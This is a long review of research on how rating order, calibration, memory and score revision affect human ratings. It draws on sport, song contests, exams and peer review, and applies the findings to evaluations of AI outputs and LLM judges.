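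O'Connor and Cheema argue that rating becomes easier with practice, and that people mistake this ease for a quality of the thing they are rating. The students said that rating had become easier, quicker and more enjoyable, but they did not believe that their scores had become more favourable. The stories came in random order, so better stories did not cause the higher scores later on. The experiment is weaker evidence about an hour of rating AI outputs, because the students had a day between stories.

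In other studies, ratings fell as the session went on. Berenbon, McHugh and Anyidoho (2024), in *Bias in job analysis survey ratings attributed to order effects*, studied a long survey that presented blocks of work tasks in random order. Respondents rated each task on importance, frequency and whether a newly certified worker needs it. Later tasks received lower ratings on average, with lower rater variance. On two of the three questions, the fall was larger among people who did not finish the survey, which fits with fatigue.

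Ratings may also fall for reasons other than fatigue. Bromley and Koch (2022), in *Later Is (Usually) Worse*, found that people describing a series of persons became more negative as they went on. They attribute this to people describing each person by what set them apart from the earlier ones, which is more often a fault than a merit.

| Explanation | Good outputs shown later | Poor outputs shown later | Does expecting more outputs change the first score? |
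|---|---|---|---|
| Holding back until the scale is settled | Score higher | Score lower | Yes, it becomes milder |
| Decision by sampling | Score higher | Score lower | No |
| Rating becomes easier | Score higher | Score higher | No |
| Describing by differences | Score lower | Score lower | No |
| Fatigue, as in the job survey | Score lower | Score lower or the same | No |

Studies are most likely to lack data on poor outputs. Many current models rarely give an answer that deserves the bottom of the scale. *Order effects in the results of song contests* notes that calibration makes later judgments more extreme, not necessarily more positive. But if nearly every output is good, more extreme means higher, and calibration looks the same as a general rise in scores. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to include some clearly poor outputs and vary whether they come early or late.

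### Showing raters the range first

If raters avoid extreme grades because they don't know the range of performances, researchers could show them that range in advance. Fasold and colleagues tested this in 2015 with 57 handball coaches. Each coach graded 20 videos from a youth talent test, which showed either a dribbling course or a short gymnastics exercise. The coaches saw the videos in separate random orders and graded each one right after watching it, on a 13-step scale from 1.0 (best) to 5.0 (worst). Before grading, about half the coaches watched the two best and the two worst performances from earlier tests.

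The table shows how often coaches gave a 1.0 or a 5.0. The dribbling groups gave 300 grades each, and the gymnastics groups gave 260 each.

| Test | Saw the range first? | Extreme grades, videos 1–10 | Extreme grades, videos 11–20 | Share of all grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dribbling | Yes | 11 | 9 | 6.67% |
| Dribbling | No | 2 | 8 | 3.33% |
| Gymnastics | Yes | 15 | 14 | 11.15% |
| Gymnastics | No | 5 | 9 | 5.38% |

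Coaches who had seen the range gave about twice as many extreme grades, and most of the difference arose in the first ten videos. This is what the calibration account predicts. It is not what a simple version of decision by sampling predicts: with two excellent and two terrible performances fresh in mind, most others should look middling, and extreme grades should become rarer. (The coaches may also have taken the four videos as a hint to use the whole scale, which would support neither account.)

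The evidence is weak, however. The dribbling result rests on 20 extreme grades against 10. The tests for the overall difference were one-tailed, with p-values of 0.03 for dribbling and 0.008 for gymnastics. The one-tailed p-values for the shortage of extreme grades in the first ten videos, among coaches who had not seen the range, were 0.04 for dribbling and 0.06 for gymnastics. The gymnastics result therefore missed the usual 0.05 threshold even on a one-tailed test, which is easier to pass. The analysis also treated all grades as independent observations, although each coach gave 20 of them, so a single coach who favored 1.0 could account for several of the 11.

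When Fasold and colleagues also counted the second-best and second-worst grades as extreme, the pattern held for dribbling but disappeared for gymnastics. They reply that the account applies only to the outermost grades, because a 1.3 still leaves room for a better performance. This is fair, but it implies that the effect is small. If coaches gave a 1.3 to avoid a 1.0, the videos at the start lost about a third of a grade.

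The study also does not show whether seeing the range made the grades more accurate, because Fasold and colleagues counted extreme grades without checking whether the right children received them.

Given this evidence, the method may be worth trying for AI outputs, since four practice examples would take a rater a few minutes. The examples should probably show both ends of the range, because starting at only one end seems to have shifted the later scores of Toker and colleagues' annotators. Arteaga's results for respondents who imagined both extremes before rating are also weakly encouraging.

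The examples have to be recent. Fasold and colleagues assumed that the best and worst performances are much the same from year to year, which is reasonable for eleven-year-olds dribbling a ball but not for language models. Suppose examples from last year's systems span impressions from 20 to 60, and a new model's answer has an impression of 80. Its range value is (80 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 1.5, which is above the maximum of 1. The rater must either give every good answer the top score, and so lose the differences between them, or abandon the range learned from the examples. It would be safer to take the examples from a small pilot with the current outputs.

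### What translation scores show

The closest evidence for AI outputs comes from *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* (Knowles and Lo, 2024), which analyses ratings from the 2022 Conference on Machine Translation. Annotators scored translated sentences from 0 to 100. For six language pairs, all annotators also scored a shared set of up to 100 sentences. The sentences, their order and their context were the same for everyone, so any differences in scores on this set came from the annotators.

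Annotators used the scale very differently. One never gave less than 52, another put all 100 scores between 83 and 87, and a third placed 98 of the 100 scores close to three marks on the slider. For English to Japanese, the median rank correlation between two annotators was only 0.25.

These habits were stable. Knowles and Lo compared each annotator's scores on the shared set with the same person's scores on hundreds or thousands of other sentences, and the range and shape of the two distributions were usually similar. Settling on a scale therefore does not seem to bring raters to a common one. For example, an annotator whose scores fall between 83 and 87 may have a settled scale that the other annotators don't share.

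An annotator's scale could shift during the first ten ratings and still look stable over thousands, because such an early shift would hardly show in a histogram. Knowles and Lo leave open whether annotators recalibrate as they go. The shared set can't show whether they do, because everyone saw it in the same order and at most seven of its sentences appeared twice.

In the conference's crowd ratings from 2018 to 2020, some sentences appeared twice without any surrounding text, and the average difference between the two scores was not significantly different from zero. If the repeats usually came later, this counts against a general rise or fall within a session. The average can't reveal calibration, though, because higher scores for good sentences and lower scores for poor ones would cancel out. Carry-over among Mathur and colleagues' good workers shrank by about two-thirds over 100 translations,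 which is better evidence of settling, but it concerns the influence of the previous score, not the use of extremes.

Knowles and Lo also examined how annotators score sentences that follow very bad ones. To check that annotators were paying attention, the organisers had repeated some documents with several sentences deliberately damaged. Each unchanged sentence therefore had one score from the original document and one from the damaged copy. Unchanged sentences that came after a damaged one scored an average of 1.9 points lower in the damaged copy than in the original, over 8,924 pairs. Those that came before any damage scored an average of 0.26 points higher, over 2,378 pairs.

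The range formula predicts the opposite. If a terrible sentence lowers Smin from 20 to 0 while Smax stays at 60, a sentence with an impression of 50 rises from 0.75 to 0.83. The observed result probably differs because the sentences belonged to one document. A damaged sentence can make the next one harder to follow or less consistent with the rest, and annotators who have read nonsense may stop trusting the translation. Separate answers from different chatbots have no such connection, so this result does not establish that bad outputs generally lower the ratings of later ones.

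The effect was not universal either. The most common difference was zero even after damage. For English to Japanese, the scores dropped by 0.86 points before any damage and 0.74 after it, so the damage made no visible difference. The effect appeared in crowd ratings from 2019 and 2020 but not in those from 2021.

Researchers also use "calibration" for a correction they make after rating ends. Licht, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs*, gave evaluators a common set of 1,000 translations paired with English references. They adjusted scores with the formula *f(x) = βx + α*, choosing α and β to align averages on the common set and on human translations. This adjustment can correct for evaluators who are harsh throughout, but not for a scale that shifts during the session, because α and β stay the same from the first score to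 the last.

### How far the sports results carry over

No study of AI outputs has repeated the key experiments from sport. The closest result comes from Arteaga's study of AI-generated photographs, where later scores were less extreme in both significant order differences, whereas calibration predicts more extreme ones. This is weak evidence against calibration, because each person rated only three images, but it shows that the pattern from sport does not always appear.

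Calibration is most likely to matter when raters give one overall quality score on a scale with few points, such as the 1-to-5 ratings in KnowVis. It should matter less on a 100-point slider, and least when raters count specific errors, since they can do that without a sense of the range. The effect of stakes is harder to judge. A crowd worker has less reason than a referee to worry about looking inconsistent, unless the platform rejects workers whose repeated scores disagree.

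The experiment with one gymnastics performance would be cheap to repeat with chatbot answers. Researchers could show several hundred people the same answer, tell half of them that 30 more will follow, and compare how often each group uses the ends of the scale. Doing this with a few answers, some excellent and some poor, would show whether the effect exists for AI outputs and roughly how large it is.

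Until then, session length is a rough guide to how large a share of the ratings could be affected. Fasold and colleagues put the unsettled phase at nine or ten judgments, based on earlier work with referees and coaches. If raters of AI outputs are similar, the phase would cover about a tenth of a 100-item session, half of a 20-item one, and all of a session in which a rater scores only four chatbots' answers.

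## Scoring after each output or after the whole series

If raters avoid extreme scores until they know the range of outputs, an obvious remedy is a deferred form, which they fill in after seeing every output. Unkelbach and Memmert suggest this remedy for judges in general, though with reservations.

Psychologists call scoring after each item "step-by-step" judgment and scoring after the whole series "end-of-sequence" judgment. They have studied both in song contests, oral exams and mock trials. No one seems to have randomly assigned raters of AI outputs to score either after each output or after the whole series, so most of the evidence comes from other fields.

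### A model of one changing belief

The best-known theory of how the two procedures differ is the belief-adjustment model, which Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992. It describes how a person revises a belief as evidence comes in. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, write each revision as:

*Cₖ = Cₖ₋₁ + wₖ × (s(eₖ) − R)*

Cₖ is the strength of the belief, from 0 to 1, after the *k*th piece of evidence. The strength of that piece is s(eₖ), R is a reference point, and wₖ is a weight. When the person is judging whether a claim is true, R is 0 and s(eₖ) ranges from −1 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly for). The weight is 1 − Cₖ₋₁ for supporting evidence and Cₖ₋₁ for opposing evidence, so opposing evidence lowers a strong belief more than a weak one.

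Suppose someone is deciding whether a chatbot is reliable and starts at 0.5. They will read one good answer, with a strength of 0.6, and one bad answer, with a strength of −0.6. If the good answer comes first, the belief rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 and then falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32. If the bad answer comes first, the belief falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68. The later answer counts for more, which is a recency effect. (A primacy effect is the opposite.)

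For two answers of strength *a* and −*a*, the gap between the two orders is *a*². The gap is 0.36 here, but would be 0.04 if the strengths were 0.2 and −0.2. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) confirmed this pattern in experiments. Recency was larger when the conflicting pieces of evidence were further apart, and it persisted after training.

When all the evidence points the same way, order makes no difference. For example, two pieces of evidence with strengths of 0.6 and 0.2 raise a belief from 0.5 to 0.84 in either order. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *INFORMATION SEQUENCE, RESPONSE MODE AND ASSET VALUATION JUDGMENT*, list both predictions: strong recency for mixed evidence and no order effect for consistent evidence.

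These calculations assume that the person updates after every answer. Someone who responds only at the end can combine the evidence first and adjust once. Hogarth and Einhorn predict that this produces primacy in short, simple tasks. For example, if the first answer counted twice as much as the second, the combined strength would be (2 × 0.6 − 0.6) / 3 = 0.2 with the good answer first, and the belief would end at 0.6. With the bad answer first, it would end at 0.4.

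For complex tasks, they predict recency under both procedures. Holding many items in mind is hard, so people save effort by updating as they go, even if no one asks for their opinion until the end.

In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (2025), Qiao and Lagnado tested these predictions with 159 people who judged a criminal case. The evidence came in two sets of four pieces, one set from the prosecution and one from the defence. People who judged after every piece put the probability of guilt at 0.67 on average when the prosecution came last and 0.48 when the defence did. People who judged only after each complete set showed no significant order effect.

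The recency under step-by-step judgment fits the model, but the absence of an order effect in the other group does not, since a criminal case is presumably complex. In a second study, participants judged the first set of evidence piece by piece and the second set all at once, and again the order effect was not significant (60.7% against 55.4%). Clear recency therefore depended on people stopping to judge each piece, not only on which evidence they saw last.

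The participants had also estimated how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if not. Their step-by-step judgments roughly matched what Bayes' rule gives for those estimates. But if the strength of each piece is fixed, Bayes' rule gives the same final answer whatever order the evidence comes in. So the order must have changed how strong the evidence seemed, unless small errors built up over the eight judgments.

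The meta-analysis *Predicting Serial Position Effects* gives a reason not to rely heavily on the model. It found that the volume of information and the need to recall it probably influence order effects, but that the results as a whole undermine some of the model's key assumptions.

A larger problem is that the model describes a single belief that changes with each new piece of evidence. When a rater scores four chatbots' answers, each answer has its own score, and B's answer is not meant as evidence about A's. A recency effect in the model means that the last piece of evidence has the most influence on a single verdict, not that the last output gets the highest score. If D came last and were terrible, recency would lower a verdict on the whole set, but D's own score should be low wherever it appears.

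The model is more relevant when a rater gives one overall score to a long conversation or judges one system from several of its answers. In these cases, asking for a score after every turn could give the last turn more weight in the final judgment. When each output gets its own score, contests are a closer comparison.

### Later singers do better under both procedures

Before 1975, judges in the Eurovision Song Contest gave all their scores at the end, and the organisers later switched to scoring after each song (Marris, 2005, *Compete last, finish first*). Bruine de Bruin (2005), in *Save the last dance for me*, found that scores rose with position in the running order under both procedures. Scores also rose with position in the World and European figure skating championships, where judges score each skater right after the routine.

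*Important Eurovision research* (Dean, 2019) reports that, in data from 1957 to 2003, the first act had a 6% chance of winning and the last act a 13% chance. If these are shares of the 47 contests held in those years, they represent only about three wins and six wins. The trend in scores across all positions is stronger evidence than the difference between two positions.

Data from later contests allow a rough comparison of the two procedures. *Order effects in the results of song contests* covers Eurovision finals from 2009 to 2012 and New Wave, a contest for young pop singers, from 2005 to 2016. In both, a draw decided the running order. The correlations below are positive if acts that performed later placed higher.

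| Judges | When they judged | Correlation between performing later and placing higher | One-tailed p-value | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurovision juries | After all the songs | 0.140 | 0.081 | 101 |
| Eurovision television voters | After all the songs | 0.205 | 0.020 | 101 |
| New Wave judges | After each song | 0.188 | Below 0.001 | 576 |

These effects are modest. In a New Wave round with 16 acts, the last act could expect to finish almost three places higher than the first, and running order explained about 3.5% of the variation in results. The correlation between running order and results was suspiciously high in the 2013 contest, at 0.621, and excluding that contest lowered the overall correlation to 0.149.

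The deferred and immediate figures are similar, but each Eurovision correlation has a margin of error of roughly 0.2. Deferred scoring could therefore have halved the order effect without our being able to detect it in these data. The contests also differ in scoring method as well as timing, since Eurovision juries rank songs while New Wave judges hold up score cards. Bruine de Bruin compares procedures within one contest, but across different decades.

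Even with a random draw, quality can still differ by position, because later contestants can watch earlier ones and try harder. AI outputs generated before the rating starts don't have this problem, because answer D is the same text whether the rater sees it first or fourth. A rating study could therefore measure the effect of position more cleanly than a song contest can.

The order effect for AI outputs might not run in the same direction as the one for performers. Marris reports Bruine de Bruin's suggestion that judges focus on what each performer adds to the earlier ones. Among skilled performers, most new features are good, so later performers benefit. The behavioural economist Dan Ariely replied that scores might fall over a series where faults are more noticeable. This may apply to raters who are looking for factual errors in chatbot answers.

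Studies of food and drink also give mixed results. *In the real world people prefer their last whisky* analysed 136 tastings of seven whiskies each, and found that the last whisky got the highest ratings and was most often the favourite. But *Serial Position Bias Among Experts* (Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego, 2025) found that the judges of *The Great British Bake Off*, a television baking contest, favoured the first dish they tasted when ranking dishes blind, even though they waited until the end to rank them.

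### An exam experiment where waiting helped

In the fourth experiment of *A calibration explanation of serial position effects in evaluative judgments* (2012), by Unkelbach, Ostheimer, Fasold and Memmert, judges graded a series of oral exams only after they had seen all of them. Judges usually avoid extreme grades for the first exams, but according to Fasold and colleagues, grading at the end prevented this. Unkelbach and Memmert describe the evidence as preliminary.

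If waiting works in exams, why didn't it work in Eurovision?

The two studies may concern different order effects. The exam experiment tested whether judges avoid extreme grades early on. In Eurovision, the average score rose with position, and this kind of caution would cause that rise only if judges thought nearly all the songs were good. Scoring after the whole series could therefore remove the caution but leave another cause, such as the comparison with earlier performers that Bruine de Bruin describes.

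Judges may also form silent scores. Bruine de Bruin proposes that they form an impression of each performer straight away, whatever the official procedure. Unkelbach and Memmert raise the same worry about exams and suspect that judges may be unable to watch a performance without evaluating it. If a professor silently thinks "C" during the first exam, that C can act as an anchor at the end, and the professor may adjust it too little.

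In this case, raters using a deferred form would still form early scores, but the form would not record them. The rater of the four chatbots might think "about 70" while reading A, then write down 68 an hour later because they still remember the 70.

Silent scores explain the Eurovision result well, but they make the exam result harder to explain. If judges silently avoided extreme grades for early exams and then adjusted too little, their final grades should still have shown that avoidance. Perhaps a silent impression is vaguer than a grade. A professor who thinks "that was very good" has not yet chosen between an A and a B, so has no reason to worry about consistency, but the impression can still include a comparison with earlier students. Waiting until the end to score would then remove the caution that comes from committing to a number, but keep any bias already in the impression. This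 would fit both results, though neither study tested it.

Raters may instead have no stored scores and reconstruct their opinions at the end. In *Predicting serial position effects and judgment errors in retrospective evaluations*, Hoffmann and Hosch contrast these two accounts, in which people either update an impression as they go or retrieve their experiences from memory when asked. The second account could explain why scoring at the end favours late songs even if judges keep no silent scores, because judges remember the late songs better.

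An experiment on AI outputs could help separate the accounts. All the raters would read the same answers in random orders and score them after reading the whole series. Half would know in advance that they would be scoring, while the other half would expect to write a short description of each answer. If the order effect comes from raters silently scoring each answer as they read, it should be weaker among those who did not expect to score. Finding no difference would be less informative, since people may judge what they read out of habit.

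### How much the rater has to remember

The main drawback of scoring after the whole series is that it relies on the rater's memory. Fasold and colleagues consider end-of-sequence judgments practical for short series, but not for talent tests with many participants, where the final assessment depends on memory capacity. They add that such judgments are vulnerable to primacy and recency effects.

Fading memory adds noise to scores and also biases them, because a rater who only partly remembers A will probably guess that it was closer to average than it was. Suppose the average output deserves 70 and the rater remembers 60% of how far A was from that average. If A deserved 90, the rater will give it 70 + 0.6 × 20 = 82, and if it deserved 40, the rater will give it 52. An output the rater has just seen would get the score it deserved.

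Early scores would then be too mild, just as they are when raters hold back on an immediate form. In a short series, a deferred form could remove this caution without much loss of memory, as may have happened in the exam experiment. In a long series, it could replace caution with forgetting as the cause of mild early scores, and the data would look much the same. Both causes would give good outputs higher scores when they appear late, so a similar trend under the two procedures doesn't prove that raters reach their judgments in the same way.

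*Bias by Necessity* (2026) suggests that memory load could also have the opposite effect. In two experiments with 464 people, heavier working memory load strengthened primacy, and people with more working memory capacity showed less bias (a correlation of −0.38). The participants were not scoring a series of AI outputs, so it is unclear whether load would make raters favour the first output in a session or only give early information more influence over a single judgment.

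The number of outputs is a poor measure of how much raters have to remember. Twenty 15-word captions total only 300 words, which fit on the rating form. Raters then have to remember almost nothing, but the form becomes a joint display, which has its own effects.

Four reports of 5,000 words each are much harder to score after the whole series. Reading them takes well over an hour, and few raters will reread 20,000 words to fill in a form, even if they can easily reopen the reports. By the end, a rater may remember a misquoted source but not which report it was in. Such mix-ups are most likely when every output answers the same prompt, because the outputs cover the same material.

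Raters can't skim video, so watching ten three-minute clips again takes half an hour. A thumbnail can remind the rater which clip was which, but it can't show whether the motion was smooth or the sound matched the lips. Similarly, a transcript of synthetic speech preserves the words but not the voice. Even short clips take time to watch. The 20 dribbling videos in Fasold and colleagues' handball study lasted about nine minutes in total. With a deferred form, the coaches would have had to recall the first child after watching 19 others do the same exercise.

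For captions and short answers, scoring at the end, with the outputs shown again, is therefore a reasonable choice if the aim is to compare them on one scale. For long reports and videos, scoring after each output is safer. As a compromise for long outputs, raters could note specific errors after each one and give scores only at the end. The notes would preserve details that raters would otherwise forget, and "wrong date in the second paragraph" is less likely to become an anchor than a provisional score of 70. But this is an inference from how memory and anchoring work, and writing the notes would take extra time.

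### Timing the question for a model judge

Researchers often test a model judge by comparing its scores with people's. If order shifts both sets of scores in the same direction, the scores may agree partly for that reason. If it shifts them in opposite directions, they may differ on outputs that would otherwise get the same score from both.

The second case is a real possibility. In *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* (2026), Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths studied whether a language model's judgment depends on whether it must give it while the evidence is arriving or only at the end. This timing influences primacy and recency in people, and many of the models diverged from the human pattern. Newer models also had stronger position biases than their predecessors. Like the belief-adjustment model, the study concerned how evidence changes a judgment, so applying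 its result to separate scores requires a further inference.

Other work shows that the procedure matters for models too, though its effects vary. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models on questions with conflicting evidence. When the models searched for evidence in steps, the order of documents on the first page detectably affected nine of them, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. When they received all the evidence at once, nine showed no detectable effect. This resembles the mock-trial result, but the models also received different evidence in the two conditions, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

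Models that reason at length before answering are an exception to the claim that newer models are more biased. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that such models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode, were almost immune to position bias. It tested them on multiple-choice questions and questions about several documents, which have correct answers that reasoning can find. A model rating the style of a translation has less to check its rating against.

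Models that judge translations are still sensitive to order. In *FiRE* (2026), models compared pairs of translations from English to Chinese on faithfulness, fluency and consistency of style. More than 30% of these judgments changed when the two translations swapped places. Combining the criteria into a final verdict reduced this effect somewhat.

The direction of the bias can also depend on quality. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) found that models tended to favour the first option when all the options were good, and later options when quality was lower. In the song contests, people favoured later performers, though most of the performers were skilled. For good outputs, which are now common, a model judge could therefore favour the first output while a human rater favours later ones.

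Suppose two answers both deserve 80, but people add three points to whichever comes second and the model adds three to whichever comes first. If A always comes first, people give A 80 and B 83, while the model gives A 83 and B 80. The researchers might conclude that the model's ratings don't reflect something people like about B. If half the human ratings and half the model's ratings use the reverse order, both answers average 81.5 from people and from the model, so the disagreement disappears.

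A simpler solution for a model judge is to score each output in a fresh context, with no memory of the others, which takes little extra computation. *Bias by Necessity* argues that some order dependence is unavoidable in language models that process text from left to right, and that removing it exactly would take a factorially growing number of calculations. If the outputs share a context, averaging over every order would take 24 runs for four outputs and more than 3.6 million for ten.

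The fairest human comparison for these scores would be isolated ratings. An average over many raters who saw the outputs in different random orders is a cheaper but imperfect substitute. Giving the model the same order and form as the people does not make its biases match theirs.

For the same reason, researchers deciding which form to give people should run the pilot with human raters, not a model. Human scores may change a great deal between an immediate and a deferred form even if a model's scores barely change.

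## What happens when raters may change earlier scores

Permitted revision seems to combine the benefits of immediate and deferred forms. Raters score each output while it is fresh in memory and can still correct early scores after seeing the whole series.

Some evaluations of AI outputs already allow limited revision. In *Towards Unified Evaluation of Prompt Enhancers for Video Generation* (2026), experts compared two generated videos at a time on three dimensions, and could change their choices until they completed the pair. They could therefore correct a misclick or reconsider the videos on the screen, but could not revise an earlier pair after learning something relevant from a later one.

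*CLR-voyance* (2026), which evaluates AI answers about hospital patients, lets raters revise their criteria as well. Raters first edit a list of criteria with the model's answer hidden, so that it can't influence the list. They then see the answer and judge it against each criterion, but a back arrow lets them return and refine the list, so the answer can still influence it. A rater who does this may have found a real gap in the criteria, or may be fitting the criteria to one answer.

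No study seems to have given some raters of AI outputs locked scores and others permitted revision while keeping everything else the same. The case for revision therefore has to rest on its separate steps. Revision improves a set of scores only if:

1. early scores are misplaced, compared with what the rater would give after seeing the whole series;
2. the rater notices;
3. the rater goes back;
4. the rater moves the score far enough;
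5. the change adds no new bias.

The losses at each step of revision multiply. For example, if raters notice half of their misplaced scores, return to half of those, and move each one three-quarters of the way to the correct score, revision removes only about 19% of the total error.

The claim that early scores are misplaced is the easiest to defend. Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, express the problem as a formula for the score of the *t*th item:

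*yₜ = x(t, rₜ) + noise*

Here *rₜ* is the item's rank among the items so far, counting from the worst, and *x* is a function that turns position and rank into a score. In the four-chatbot example, A has rank 1 of 1 when the rater gives it 70. Any other answer would also have had rank 1 of 1, so in this model A's first score contains no information about its quality. Once the rater has seen D, A ranks second from the bottom of four, and a score given then would reflect that rank.

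Someone who has used chatbots for years can tell a good answer from a bad one without seeing others first, and Wang and Pananjady extend their model to include such knowledge. The first score is then informative but less precise than later ones, so revision can still improve it.

### Noticing the problem and going back

Raters of AI outputs sometimes notice that their standard has changed. Several participants in *Who Validates the Validators?* noticed this and wanted to change their earlier grades. They had changed a rule they could put into words, such as whether every entity must be a proper noun. A gradual drift is harder to notice. The students who rated short stories for O'Connor and Cheema became more generous over two weeks but did not believe that they had. Letting raters revise their scores is therefore more likely to fix inconsistencies caused by a changed criterion than those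 caused by a gradual shift in how generously they score.

Even people who have a reason to revise often leave their scores alone. At many computer science conferences, reviewers score a paper, read the authors' reply and may then change the score. *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2024) collects figures from several of these conferences. At NeurIPS 2016, a large machine learning conference, reviewers changed the scores in only 1,193 of 12,154 reviews, or 9.8%. At ACL 2018, a conference on language technology, they changed 13% of scores. Some replies were presumably unconvincing, so we can't tell from these figures how many scores *should* have changed. But for only about a third of the NeurIPS reviews did the reviewer take part in the discussion after the reply, so many reviewers probably never reconsidered.

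Exams provide far more data on revising earlier responses. *Investigation of answer changes on the USMLE® Step 2 Clinical Knowledge examination* analysed more than 27,000 people taking a US medical licensing exam. Most changed a few answers, and doing so raised their scores more often than it lowered them. In an earlier study of medical exams, described in *Answer changing in multiple choice assessment change that answer when in doubt*, 55% of changes went from wrong to right, 25% from right to wrong and 20% from one wrong answer to another.

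Many people nevertheless believe that a first answer is usually best. In a survey for *Pathology program directors beliefs on changing answers and literature review*, 83% of the directors had heard that changing answers tends to hurt. *Identification of parameters for electronic distance examinations* also found that veterinary students changed few answers, and suggests this belief as one reason. Raters who share this belief might keep a score they doubt.

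The exam results are encouraging, but they don't justify telling raters to change more scores. Students choose which answers to change, presumably the ones they have most reason to doubt. Any further changes would be to answers they doubt less, so the gain should be smaller. A student can also work out the correct answer to an exam question on a second attempt, while a rater who wonders whether an answer deserves 70 or 60 has nothing comparable to check.

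Raters also have less incentive than students to go back, because a student has a grade at stake, while a crowd worker paid per item loses money by reopening an old one. If returning to A takes several clicks and another five minutes of reading, raters may rarely revise their scores even when they are allowed to. A joint display, such as the one in Contrastive ESA, removes most of this effort.

### Do people stick too closely to their first score?

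A rater who goes back to an earlier output sees or remembers its old score. If that score acts as an anchor, the rater will adjust it in the right direction but not far enough.

Liu and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial of peer review rather than AI outputs. They recruited 108 computer science researchers, nearly all PhD students, and had each review the same invented paper. An animated chart showed the paper's main result. The 54 in the control group saw the full animation, in which a rating rose from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. The other 54 saw only a frozen first frame, in which it rose from 2.21 to 2.23.

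After each participant in the second group submitted a review, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault and had them reload the page. The animation now worked, and the experimenter asked them to edit their review. Because the fault was technical, participants had no reason to mark the authors down for it. They also didn't know the study was about revision, since the experimenter had told them it was about new kinds of media in papers. Without anchoring, their revised scores should match those of the control group.

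The trial measured differences with a statistic called *A*, the chance that a randomly chosen control score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other group, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means neither group tends to score higher.

| Score | Mean before revision | Mean after revision | Control mean | *A* before revision | *A* after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 | 0.59 (p = 0.058) | 0.50 (p = 0.61) |
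| Evaluation (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 | 0.64 (p = 0.0096) | 0.49 (p = 0.61) |

The Evaluation score covers how well the evidence supports the paper's conclusions, which is what the chart affected most directly. Reviewers raised this score to the control group's level and closed about three-quarters of the gap in the Overall score. Liu and colleagues report finding no evidence of anchoring.

The trial was too small to rule out a large effect on the Overall score. In an appendix to the preprint, Liu and colleagues give the variance of these scores as 2.53 after revision and 2.00 in the control group. With 54 people in each group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 points. But the gap before revision was only 0.52 points, so even if every reviewer had refused to change anything, the trial would have had little better than an even chance of detecting it. Their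 scores would then have stayed as they were before revision, and the table gives a p-value of 0.058 for those scores, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The Evaluation score is a better test because it showed a clear gap before revision. *A* was 0.64 before revision, and its 95% confidence interval afterwards runs from 0.38 to 0.59. This rules out the possibility that reviewers ignored the working chart altogether, but anchoring could still have preserved up to about two-thirds of the original difference, as measured by *A*.

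On a coarse scale, a low rate of revision is weak evidence of anchoring. Only 15 of the 54 reviewers changed their Overall score, nine by one point and six by two, and 28 changed no score at all. But reviewers could give only whole numbers, so a gap of half a point would close if half of them moved by one point and the rest stayed where they were.

The result may not extend to less confident raters. The 41 confident reviewers who revised ended with an Overall mean of 6.00, the same as the 41 confident controls. The 13 unconfident reviewers who revised ended with a mean of 5.62, compared with 6.15 for the 13 unconfident controls. These groups are much too small to support a firm conclusion, and Liu and colleagues treat the comparison only as a reason for further research. But if the difference is real, it is a problem for evaluations in which raters are often unsure of their scores.

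The trial also made revision unusually easy, because the experimenter asked for it and the paper itself had visibly improved. A rater who returns to chatbot A finds the same answer as before. Only the rater's standard has changed, which seems a weaker reason to change a score.

Research on advice suggests that people can cling to their own opinions when the new evidence is less clear-cut. In three studies by Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), people estimated quantities with the help of other people's opinions. Some had enough information to form their own view first, while others had only the opinions. Those who formed their own view stuck to it and were less accurate but more confident. This doesn't contradict the trial, because other people's opinions are easier to dismiss than a chart that turns out to be broken. A change of standard during a rating session is probably harder to dismiss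 than other people's opinions but easier to dismiss than a broken chart.

The length of the rating scale may also affect how far raters revise. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* reports seven studies in which 5,279 people estimated unknown quantities. In one, people were less likely to adjust by at least 6 units when 6 was the maximum than when they could adjust by up to 15. They seem to have avoided adjustments that looked extreme for the range, whatever their absolute size. If raters do the same, moving a score from 3 to 5 on a five-point scale will feel drastic because it is the largest upward move available. Revision would then work worst on short scales, where caution about early scores is likely to be strongest.

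Staying close to the first score is not always a mistake. Suppose a rater scored A at 70 and would score it at 60 on a fresh reading. If the two scores differ only because of random error and are equally reliable, their average, 65, is a better estimate than either. But if the rater has since learned from D that A left out a drug interaction, 70 is out of date and 65 is still too high, so revising only to 65 would be anchoring.

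### Does a second look make ratings more accurate?

The best evidence for AI outputs comes from translation. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, asked professional translators to re-examine marked errors in machine translations of news. Raters using their method highlight each error and label its type and severity, and a formula turns the marks into a score.

Eight raters rated Chinese-to-English translations and ten rated English-to-German ones. On the second pass, a rater received a translation with marks already on it and could keep, change or delete them and add new ones. The marks came from the same rater, another rater or an automatic system, and the raters did not know which. The table shows what raters did with human marks, as percentages of the number of existing marks.

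| | Own marks, Chinese–English | Own marks, English–German | Another rater's, Chinese–English | Another rater's, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 81.3% | 83.4% | 61.9% | 67.3% |
| Changed | 7.8% | 6.4% | 12.8% | 11.7% |
| Deleted | 10.9% | 10.2% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| Added | 30.1% | 41.0% | 59.2% | 54.6% |

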